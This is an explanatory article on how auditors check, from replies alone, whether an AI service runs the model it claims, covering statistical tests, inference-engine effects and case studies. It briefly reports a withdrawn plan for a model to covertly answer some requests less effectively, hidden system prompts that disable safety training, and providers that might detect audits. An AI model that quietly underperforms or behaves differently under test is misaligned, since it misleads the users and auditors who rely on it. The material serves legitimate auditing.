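# Verifying which AI model is deployed by comparing its behavior with a reference

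## Why the model behind a service may not be the one claimed

Behavioral verification of a deployed AI model means checking, from replies alone, whether an online service runs the model its provider names. Most users of large language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, never have a copy of the model. They send a prompt to an address that a company runs and get text back. An address that offers one named model is an endpoint, and the model named is the claimed model. An outsider can check the claim by comparing the endpoint's replies with a reference, which is either a copy of the model or a set of its replies that the outsider knows to be genuine.

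Only the provider can see which model is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that this gives providers a commercial motive to substitute a smaller model, which costs less to run while the customer pays the same advertised price. They add that a provider with overloaded machines may send some requests to a variant with spare capacity, without meaning any harm.

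### What a model is and how it answers

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has about 405 billion of them. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with enough hardware can run a genuine copy, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret.

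The model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

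where T is the temperature, a setting that the provider or the user chooses. Take two candidate tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero the top-scoring token wins every time. So one model can give many different replies to one prompt, and a change of temperature alters the pattern of replies while the weights stay exactly as they were.

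Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these pᵢ. With one log-probability, an auditor can calculate directly a probability that would otherwise take many sampled replies to estimate. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens at each step, Together.ai returned them for a single token, and Anthropic returned none.

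Three common ways of altering or copying a model are quantization, fine-tuning and distillation. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the memory for Llama-3.1-405B from roughly 810 gigabytes to 405, and the rounding shifts the scores slightly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights and can change style, knowledge or willingness to refuse. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) recounts that Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher for smaller Llama 4 models, and Anthropic has accused outsiders of distilling Claude on a large scale to train competing models. A student can pick up its teacher's habits, so replies that resemble the teacher's do not show that the teacher wrote them.

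### Comparing two sets of replies

Asking a model its name cannot settle which model a service is running. Cai and colleagues asked four open models to identify themselves, 500 times each, and the models gave at most a family name and a developer. They answered correctly less than 5% of the time when asked for their size or whether they had been quantized. A hidden instruction telling a model that it was Llama, made by Meta, often made it get even the family name wrong. Wrong answers can also cast suspicion on honest providers. In a forum thread titled *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*, a customer of the coding tool Cursor suspected a swap. Cursor replied that it never swaps the model a customer has chosen, and that Claude models misidentify themselves even when users reach them through Anthropic directly.

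An auditor can collect replies from the endpoint and from the claimed model, then test whether they appear to come from the same distribution. This is called a two-sample test. Its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that the endpoint and the claimed model give each possible reply with the same probability.

Suppose an auditor repeatedly sends the prompt "Flip a coin and name the side", and the claimed model answers "heads" half the time. The auditor collects ten replies from the reference and ten from the endpoint, having decided in advance to raise a flag if the two counts of "heads" differ by five or more. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, chance alone produces a gap that large about 4% of the time. This is the false-alarm rate. If the endpoint secretly runs another model that answers "heads" 80% of the time, the test raises a flag in only 23% of attempts. This is the test's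 power against this particular substitute, and it is so low that the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that the endpoint runs the claimed model.

With a hundred replies from each side and a threshold of 15, the false-alarm rate stays near 4% and the power rises to about 99%. But if the provider diverts only one request in five to the other model, the endpoint answers "heads" 56% of the time overall, and the same test detects the substitution in about 12% of attempts.

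A real auditor does not know the claimed model's true rate of "heads" and has to estimate from the data how often chance alone would produce such a gap. One method, which Cai and colleagues use on whole passages of text, is to pool all the replies and repeatedly split them at random into two groups. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a gap at least as large as the real one. With eight "heads" on one side and two on the other, that share is about 2.3%, which is below the usual 5% cut-off, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

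A test can show that a service behaves differently from the reference model without showing why. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that an endpoint that fails to reproduce the official model's behavior may be unstable or badly configured. They count only a match with a specific other model as evidence of a swap, and they say that even a match does not prove one.

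### Five situations that can look alike from outside

The simplest cause is substitution, in which the provider answers with a model other than the one it claims and doesn't say so. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, such as one with 8 billion weights when the customer ordered 70 billion, or it may be another company's model. In two of the best-known public cases, which differ slightly from this, the published score came from one model and the public got another.

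In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Users soon noticed that the model on LMArena behaved very differently from the Maverick that other providers were serving. The rating belonged to what Meta's announcement called "an experimental chat version" (quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 4*), so anyone who chose Maverick for its rating received a different model from the one rated. LMArena said the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced by Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the released version to the site. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's replies in these comparisons were longer and more heavily formatted,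 with frequent emoticons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found that LMArena let providers test several private variants at once without having to release any, and that Meta had done so just before the Llama 4 launch. "Substitution" may be too strong a word, since the entry's name included "Experimental".

OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case because the developer confirmed the difference. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, tested a preview of o3. It scored 76% at a low computing budget and 88% with the limit lifted. The o3 that went on sale the following April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model that was fine-tuned for chat and products, could take images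 as input, and used less computing power than the preview. OpenAI also said that the preview had been trained on 75% of the first puzzle dataset. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change of model.

A provider that serves a cheaper, quantized version of the claimed model is harder to judge. The weights are still derived from the right model, and most replies will read the same. Whether the customer has a complaint depends on what the provider promised. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, offers quantized weights as a money-saving option that is on by default, according to a Taiwanese news report citing the trade site MarkTechPost (商傳媒, *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據*, 2026).

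With disclosed routing, a service sends some requests to another model and tells the user. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, works this way. Separate AI systems screen each request, and if they detect one that involves cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempted distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions and promised to inform users each time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps switch models automatically and show a notice, while the main programming interface blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer has opted in to a fallback. Fable 5 also has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners with some safeguards lifted.

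This arrangement can mislead an auditor. After a switch, the apps stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A single prompt that triggers a switch early on could therefore fill a sample with replies from Opus. Thousands of systematic test prompts might themselves look like distillation. The apps label each switched reply with the model that answered, but the provider writes the label, and checking it without trusting the provider requires something like a cryptographic proof.

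Tampering is undisclosed alteration of the claimed model, for instance by fine-tuning it on data the customer isn't told about. Fable 5 came close to this in its first days. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, described a further safeguard for requests about building frontier AI models. Fable 5 would keep answering these requests itself, less effectively and with no sign to the user, rather than hand them over to another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that angry researchers called it sabotage. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that these requests, too, would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8". Anthropic had disclosed the policy, on one page of a 319-page document, but hid each use of it, so the case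 falls between tampering and routing. It would also have been very hard to detect from outside, because a thousand prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic would probably have included no affected requests.

Last, the behavior of a model served under the same name can change without announcement. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report Anthropic published that September, describes two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, and its effect grew from August 29. The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company denied ever degrading quality on purpose. Even so, correct comparisons of the same endpoint in late July and early September could have given different results.

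### Who needs the answer

Buyers have the most direct interest in knowing which model they are using. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a company that builds a product on it is paying for a particular level of ability. The company has usually also tested its product with that model, so even a substitute of equal quality could break the product.

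A research paper about a named model's behavior is of little use if another model produced the replies, and neither the researchers nor their readers can tell whether this happened. Zhang and colleagues found unofficial resellers' endpoints in 187 academic papers. Official endpoints can also switch models. Anthropic notes that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on tasks where Fable 5's safeguards trigger, so a biology study that names Fable 5 and ignores the switching notices may largely describe Opus.

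Governments need to know how a model they examined before release relates to the one the public later uses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The following month, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). But developers often give the Center versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because the evaluators want to see what the model can do without them. The tested and released versions therefore differ by design, and a test that only checks whether they are the same would flag an honest developer.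 A government would want to know whether they differ only in the ways the developer described.

Forensic scientists have long worked on a similar problem. An examiner compares a trace from an unknown source, such as a splinter of glass on a suspect's coat, with a sample from a known source, such as a broken window. The examiner measures how closely the two agree, then considers how many other windows would have agreed just as well, a question that forensic statisticians answer with a likelihood ratio. When an auditor checks a deployed model, the endpoint's replies are the trace and the reference is the known sample. Unlike the glass examiner, the auditor can collect as many new samples as they are willing to pay for, but the provider may recognize the test and return better replies than usual.

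## Stating the claim and collecting the samples

The auditor has to settle what a provider means by "the same model" before collecting samples. The provider may be promising the same weights, the same replies with the same probabilities, or just replies of the same quality. An endpoint can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each needs its own test.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

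Two copies of a model have identical weights if every number in one file matches the corresponding number in the other. Anyone who has both files can check this by comparing their checksums, short codes that almost certainly differ if the files differ. An outside auditor has to infer whether the weights match from the model's replies, which is less reliable. The same weights can produce different replies on different software, and altered weights can produce the usual replies to every prompt the auditor tries.

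The coin-flip comparison in the previous section tested for an identical output distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, state the general version. The auditor fixes a set of prompts. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the endpoint. The simple null hypothesis is

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x in the set and every reply y,

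or Q = P for short. Testing it requires many replies but no answer key. The result covers only the chosen prompts, and any difference counts against the endpoint, even an improvement.

Equal quality is a looser standard, and testing it requires questions with known answers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends the one-sided McNemar test. Both models answer the same questions, and the auditor keeps only the questions that exactly one of them got right. An endpoint as good as the reference should be right on about half of these. Suppose there are 40 such questions and the reference got 28 of them right. If the two models were equally good, the reference would do at least that well only 0.8% of the time. In the paper's experiments, the test detected accuracy drops as small as 0.3%. However, a substitute model that got 20 of the 40 right would pass, even if its writing were very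 different from the reference's.

Gao and colleagues found that their measure of distance between two distributions correlated only moderately with the gap in accuracy on programming problems (R² of about 0.39). In one comparison, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B each solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but their output was very different because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

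The standard depends on what the customer bought. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a paper on auditing conversations, advises using scores that identify which model is answering, and testing exact likelihoods only when the contract specifies the exact configuration.

### How serving software changes the replies

Most honest providers would fail a strict test of Q = P, because a model's replies also depend on the program that runs it, called an inference engine. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured this effect in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They counted 200 inference engines and compared five popular ones with a standard reference implementation. They ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion weights at 16-bit precision and temperature zero, on one type of graphics processor, with each engine handling one request at a time.

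The largest gap came from a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Its final answers differed between the two on 27% of the 1,319 questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored about ten points lower after the same switch, while Qwen3 4B's scores varied by only 0.4 points across engines. On a standard set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the success rate against the DeepSeek model also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

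Most of the largest gaps came from settings that the engines applied automatically. Ollama inserted an extra start-of-text marker, even in the mode meant to pass prompts through unchanged. It also applied a default repetition penalty, which makes tokens the model has already used less likely. Turning off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4. So the study held the requested settings fixed, but the settings in force were different. A commercial endpoint may also apply settings that a customer didn't request, and the customer is less likely to find out.

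The remaining differences came from rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and engines reorder additions to save time. One such shortcut, which stores the processed beginning of a prompt for reuse, shifted the DeepSeek model's score on 198 hard science questions by 3.5 points, a net change of seven answers. Small errors build up across the model's layers until a different token scores highest, and the rest of the reply follows from that token. Even within one engine, changing only the routine that computes attention (the step where the model weighs earlier tokens) altered the output for 39% to 55% of prompts, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026).

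Most of these results are at temperature zero, but Pape and colleagues found that the gaps between engines were nearly as large at 0.7. Their setup left out some things that vary at a busy commercial service, such as how many requests the machine processes together, so real endpoints probably differ more.

Audits have the same problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers against a trusted endpoint, and for some models even minor configuration changes caused the test to reject an endpoint. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that a test comparing text character by character flagged one endpoint for a Mistral model in 100% of trials. The endpoint was dropping the space at the start of each reply, and the rate fell to 21% once the researchers restored the space.

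### The composite null hypothesis

The usual remedy is to widen the definition of honesty. The auditor lists the legitimate configurations, the ways of serving the claimed model that will count as honest. If C is that list and P_c is the reference's output distribution under configuration c, the composite null hypothesis is

Q = P_c for at least one c in C.

Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of the model, the published weights at 32-bit and at 16-bit precision. They compared the endpoint with each version separately and rejected only if both comparisons failed. This rule controls the false-alarm rate. If the endpoint runs the 16-bit version, and the comparison with that version fails at most, say, 1% of the time, then both comparisons fail together at most 1% of the time. But the test has less power, since a substitute now passes if it resembles either version closely enough.

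*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 16 to 19 configurations, covering temperatures, sampling cutoffs, penalties, a default system prompt (standing instructions added before the user's text) and reduced precision. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, applies a penalty on its own endpoint. When the researchers left penalties off the list, their test flagged that endpoint in 27% of simulated audits with short replies. With penalties included, the rate was at most 3.5% for any of the 17 ordinary endpoints serving the model.

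What belongs on the list depends partly on a judgment about what the provider owes its customers. Mei and colleagues count a default system prompt as legitimate, while Zhu and colleagues test whether an audit can catch a provider that secretly adds a system prompt making the model ignore its safety training. Both positions are reasonable, so the list has to name the permitted prompts. One endpoint in the *API-TAIL* study documented that it adds its own system prompt, and the test still flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. If the customer accepts such disclosed settings, the auditor should add them to the list before testing. Likewise, 4-bit weights belong on the list only if the service advertises the model as 4-bit.

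### Separating "another model answered" from "the provider cheated"

Even a correct rejection of the composite null doesn't show what caused the mismatch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. Forensic scientists handle this kind of problem with a hierarchy of propositions, which separates the questions of where a trace came from, what someone did, and whether it was a crime.

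In a burglary, "the blood came from Mr. D" is a source-level proposition, "Mr. D broke the window" is an activity-level one, and "Mr. D committed the burglary" is an offense-level one. For an endpoint, the source-level proposition might be "Llama-3.1-8B wrote these replies". Two competing activity-level propositions are that the provider set its router to send a tenth of paid requests to the smaller model, and that a fallback sent them there when the main machines were full. "The provider defrauded its customers" is an offense-level proposition. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which is guidance for England and Wales, treats dishonesty as outside the remit of science and leaves criminal liability to the court. It asks experts to make clear which level their findings address.

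Evidence that strongly supports a claim at one level can be no help with a claim at the next. Suppose the replies are a million times more probable if Llama-3.1-8B wrote them than if the 70B model did. The 8B model wrote them under both explanations of the router's behavior, so their text doesn't favor either one. Their timing might, because a router that switches to the 8B model only when overloaded should not do so during quiet hours. Gill, Hicks and colleagues, in *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*, warn that courts tend to treat the strength of a DNA match as if it also applied to how the DNA got there. They attribute two miscarriages of justice, the Jama and Adam Scott cases, to this kind of mistake.

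They also object to propositions that just insert "not". An expert can work out how probable the replies would be if "Qwen3.6-27B wrote one reply in ten", but not if "the endpoint is not running the claimed model". According to *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (2022), the competing propositions should be mutually exclusive, and the scientist should ideally write them before knowing the results, so that the results don't influence the propositions.

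### Collecting the reference and the test sample

For a model with published weights, the auditor can download the files from the developer and generate as many reference replies as needed. If the weights are secret, the best available reference is usually the developer's own endpoint. *KBF* (2026) uses this reference to check resellers. It looks for questions to which the official endpoint gives stable answers, then puts them to the reseller. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials that compared a model with itself across six deployment configurations, though that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

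This method can check a reseller's model against the developer's, but it can't verify the developer's own service. For that, Gao and colleagues suggest using replies saved from an earlier date as the reference. This detects a change since that date, but not whether the wrong model was already deployed when the replies were saved.

The prompts should resemble the use the customer cares about, because the result applies only to the kind of use tested. In Gao and colleagues' audit, programming and general instruction prompts exposed more deviating endpoints than requests to continue a Wikipedia passage. Zhu and colleagues drew their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, partly to make the test hard for a provider to recognize. Each prompt should open a new conversation, because earlier turns affect the reply. If the service discloses that it routes some requests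 elsewhere, the auditor should save its notices and analyze the rerouted replies separately.

Reference and test samples should come from the same period. Otherwise a temporary fault, such as the Claude Sonnet 4 bug of August 2025, could make an honest reseller appear to be serving a different model. Sending each prompt to both endpoints within minutes, in random order, largely removes this problem. Weights on the auditor's own machine don't change, but the software that runs them does, so the auditor should use one software version throughout.

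### Keeping records and fixing the threshold

Another expert should be able to repeat the analysis from the records alone. What to write down depends on how much of the system the auditor controls, and Pape and colleagues give a list for each case:

- For a model on the auditor's own machine: the exact weights and precision, the engine and its version, the hardware, the sampling settings, the prompt template and any optimizations.
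- For a provider's endpoint: the provider, the exact model name, the date, every parameter sent, and any version code that comes back.
- For a service that forwards requests to several providers: its routing policy, the provider and model chosen for each request where available, and whether it allowed retries or fallbacks.

The auditor should also keep the raw replies, including their exact spacing. Published research often records too little. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code, and found that only 36% named the engine. The Forensic Science Regulator wants an expert's report to include the propositions, results, background information and reasoning, plus the data and their provenance where needed. A court may separately require proof that the records are authentic.

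The auditor should choose the test, the sample size and the threshold before scoring any replies. An auditor who runs five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and reports any positive result will wrongly accuse an honest provider 23% of the time. Collecting replies until the result looks significant also makes false accusations more likely. Gao and colleagues ran up to three sets of prompts per endpoint, so they divided their 1% error rate by three when combining the results. Mei and colleagues fixed their configurations, thresholds and comparisons before scoring any reply from a commercial endpoint. *Contagious Fingerprints* recommends also fixing in advance how many replies to collect and how to combine results from different turns of a conversation.

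### A filled-in protocol

The following plan is for a hypothetical provider of Qwen3.8-27B. The configurations, sample size and decision rule come from the *API-TAIL* study. The control, schedule and rule for missing replies are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Qwen3.8-27B answers every request sent under that name. |
| Rival proposition | The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, answers one request in ten. |
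| Legitimate configurations | 19: default settings run with two random seeds, eight other combinations of temperature and sampling cutoffs, one default system prompt, three reduced-precision versions, five penalty settings. |
| Reference | The developer's published weights, on the auditor's machine. Record the checksum and engine version. |
| Calibration | Generate replies under all 19 configurations, using prompts that the audit will not use. |
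| Test sample | 200 prompts drawn from real conversations, code and math, in English and Chinese. One reply to each, in a new conversation, at the provider's default settings, up to 400 tokens. |
| Control | Send the same prompts to the developer's own endpoint, alternating with the provider's. |
| Schedule | Seven days, at random times of day and night. |
| Decision rule | Fit one temperature to the whole batch. Flag the endpoint if six or more replies remain highly improbable under the claimed model. |
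| Missing replies | Retry once and log both attempts. Start again if more than two of the 200 are still missing. |
| Conclusion if flagged | "The replies do not fit Qwen3.8-27B under any listed configuration. This finding does not address why." |

If the rule also flags the developer's endpoint, the most likely explanation is that the list of configurations is incomplete, and the auditor shouldn't accuse the provider on that evidence. If the list changes, the auditor would also need to calculate a new threshold before the audit begins.

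With these settings, Mei and colleagues' test flagged each of the 17 ordinary honest endpoints in no more than 0.2% of simulated audits. When the Qwen3.6-27B replies came from an outside provider, the test detected the one-in-ten substitution in 69% of audits with 200 requests and 93% with 400. But it almost never detected the substitution when the replies came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and one reply in four replaced. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took about eight minutes on one graphics processor.

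## Testing an endpoint against weights the auditor holds

An auditor who holds the claimed model's weights can generate as many genuine replies as they need. They can also run any reply from the endpoint through the model to get the probability it gives each token. Model Equality Testing uses only the genuine replies, while the rank-based uniformity test and API-TAIL also use the probabilities.

### Model Equality Testing

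The coin-flip test counted how often each side gave the same answer. Counting matches doesn't work for 50-token replies, because a small sample may contain no two identical replies. Gao and colleagues instead score how similar each pair of replies is. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its replies should resemble the reference replies about as closely as the reference replies resemble each other.

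A function that scores the similarity of two replies is a kernel, written k. Let y and y′ be two independent replies from the reference, and w and w′ two from the endpoint. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD², is

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(y, w)]

where E is the average over all the replies that each side might give. The first two terms measure similarity within each side, and the last measures similarity between the sides. If the two distributions are identical, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. The auditor estimates it by averaging over pairs of replies in the sample, and compares only replies to the same prompt.

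The kernel that worked best, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The auditor first pads the shorter reply with a filler token.

Suppose a prompt asks for a three-letter word, and the auditor compares letters instead of tokens, counting the positions where two replies match. CAT and CAR match in two positions, and CAT and DOT match in one. The reference answers CAT three times and CAR once, while the endpoint answers COT three times and DOT once. The six pairs within the reference's replies average 2.5 matches, as do the six pairs within the endpoint's. The 16 pairs that take one reply from each side average 1.5. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2.

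To compute the p-value, the auditor pools the eight replies and splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Two of the splits, the real one and its mirror image, give a value of 2. Another 32 give 0.25, and the other 36 give about −0.33. (The estimate can be negative, although the true distance can't.) The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

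A real audit has too many possible splits to list, so the software tries several hundred at random. An auditor with the weights can also generate fresh pairs of samples from the reference and record how much the two samples in each pair differ by chance. Gao and colleagues used the second method for most of their experiments and found that random splits gave similar statistical power.

The Hamming kernel can miss differences between the endpoint and the reference because it treats each position separately. For example, a reference might answer "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while an endpoint answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. The two never give the same reply, but "yes" and "no" are equally common in each position for both, so MMD² is exactly zero. Given enough data, kernels based on exact matches or on all shared fragments of text can detect such differences,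 but in the simulations they usually needed many more replies to reach the same power.

### What the simulations detected

Gao and colleagues measured power, the probability of detecting an altered model, by altering models on purpose. They compared each model's published weights at 32-bit precision with versions that were quantized or watermarked. Watermarking biases the choice of tokens so that the provider can later recognize the text. The prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. For each prompt, they collected an average of ten replies of up to 50 tokens from the reference and the same number from the altered version. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%.

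This median covers a wide range. The test detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B in 79% of attempts, but an 8-bit version of its successor, Llama-3.1 8B, in only 8%, barely more than the false-alarm rate. It detected 8-bit versions of both 70-billion-weight Llama models every time. Power also varied with the language of the prompts. Against one 8-bit model, Gao and colleagues found that it was 11% with English passages and 100% with French ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that power measured with one model or set of prompts holds for another.

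The test could barely detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, and adding replies improved detection only slowly. This is convenient for most audits because 16-bit weights are a standard way to serve a model, and the auditor would count them as honest.

Endpoints usually return text without showing where one token ends and the next begins, so the auditor has to compare replies character by character, as Gao and colleagues did when they audited 31 commercial endpoints in 2024. For Llama-3 8B, this lowered the test's power to detect the 8-bit version from 79% to 30%, and a 4-bit version from 93% to 38%. Collecting 50 replies per prompt instead of ten raised the power to 96% and 100%, respectively, and Gao and colleagues estimated that an audit of that size would cost less than $5.

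Even with ten replies per prompt, the character-level test detected every swap between models from different families. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. When the claimed model was Llama-3.1 70B and the endpoint ran Llama-3.1 8B, the test flagged the swap only 53% of the time. A provider would have good reason to make this swap, because the smaller model costs much less to run.

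The test also flags changes that don't involve the weights. When the reference ran at temperature 1 and the endpoint at 0.5 or 1.5, the test flagged the endpoint in at least 97% of attempts. If the auditor accepts a provider setting its own temperature, these flags are false alarms.

### The rank-based uniformity test

In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the auditor generates 100 replies to each prompt with the local copy of the model and requests only one from the endpoint. The auditor then gives all 101 replies a numerical score and sorts them. If the endpoint runs the claimed model with the same settings, its reply comes from the same distribution as the others, so it is equally likely to land at any position. Over many prompts, the positions of its replies are then spread evenly from bottom to top.

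This holds for any score, but a poor score would also spread a substitute's replies evenly. Zhu and colleagues compared five candidate scores and chose the log-rank. At each position in the reply, the auditor ranks the local model's whole vocabulary from most to least probable and notes the actual token's rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. A reply whose four tokens rank 1st, 1st, 5th and 1st has a log-rank of (0 + 0 + ln 5 + 0)/4, or about 0.40. A reply full of tokens that are improbable under the local model has a high score.

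Suppose a of the m local replies have a lower score than the endpoint's reply, and b have exactly the same score. The relative position of the endpoint's reply is

r = (a + U·b) / m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The auditor sorts the n values of r, one for each prompt, and applies the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

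Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, an even spread would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the endpoint's values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is about 0.02, which is no cause for suspicion. If they are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² is about 0.61. This is above the 5% cut-off of roughly 0.45, so the auditor would reject the claim that the endpoint runs the reference model.

Comparing replies within each prompt makes a big difference. Zhu and colleagues also tried pooling the log-rank scores from all prompts and comparing the two pools, which was weaker in every quantization test on ordinary conversations. Some prompts lead to more predictable replies than others, and in a pool this variation can hide a small change in the model.

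In the main experiments, each audit used 100 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 30 tokens. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from the substitute from none to all, and reported the average power over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and one that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
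|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank-based test clearly outperforms Model Equality Testing on two of the 4-bit models, but both tests are nearly useless against 8-bit versions. Both used 100 replies from the endpoint, less than half as many as in Gao and colleagues' simulations, so Model Equality Testing would do better with its usual number of replies.

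Hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety training were much easier to detect. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 against them, and Model Equality Testing between 0.75 and 0.82. The rank-based test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples after a single pass through the data. It was less reliable for code, where its score against the 4-bit Gemma model fell from 0.39 to 0.14.

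Zhu and colleagues also ran the same models on a different type of graphics card, which should not count as a substitution. The rank-based test flagged 6% to 9% of these trials and Model Equality Testing flagged 8% to 14%, both above the intended 5%.

### Why replacing a few replies is hard to detect

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying models with the provider's help, points out that both tests check whether the endpoint's overall output distribution is statistically consistent with the reference's. Partial substitution changes that distribution very little.

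Suppose the endpoint answers a share ρ of requests with another model, whose output distribution is M, and the rest with the claimed model. Its own distribution is then Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρM. Substituting this into the definition of MMD² gives

MMD²(P, Q) = ρ² MMD²(P, M)

If the provider replaces one reply in five, the squared distance is only 4% of its value for a complete swap, and if it replaces one in ten, only 1%. Cai and colleagues observed the effect with large Llama models. When only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version, the power of Model Equality Testing fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

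The rank-based test has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts it needs is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of ranks and a uniform distribution. That squared distance shrinks in proportion to ρ², so if a provider halves its rate of substitution, the auditor needs about four times as many prompts.

But each replaced reply comes entirely from another model. If the auditor could recognize even some of these replies individually, the number recognized would fall only in proportion to ρ. API-TAIL tries to recognize them individually.

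### How API-TAIL scores a reply

The auditor runs each reply from the endpoint through the local copy of the claimed model. At position t, the model gives each token v in its vocabulary a probability pₜ(v), which depends on the temperature T. The surprisal of the actual token yₜ is

sₜ = −log pₜ(yₜ)

so an improbable token has a high surprisal. Some positions are naturally harder to predict than others, such as the first word of a story compared with the second half of a common phrase. The auditor therefore subtracts the surprisal to be expected at that position, which is the entropy Hₜ, and also calculates the variance σₜ²:

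Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

σₜ² = Σᵥ pₜ(v) [−log pₜ(v) − Hₜ]²

The score of the whole reply is

z(T) = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

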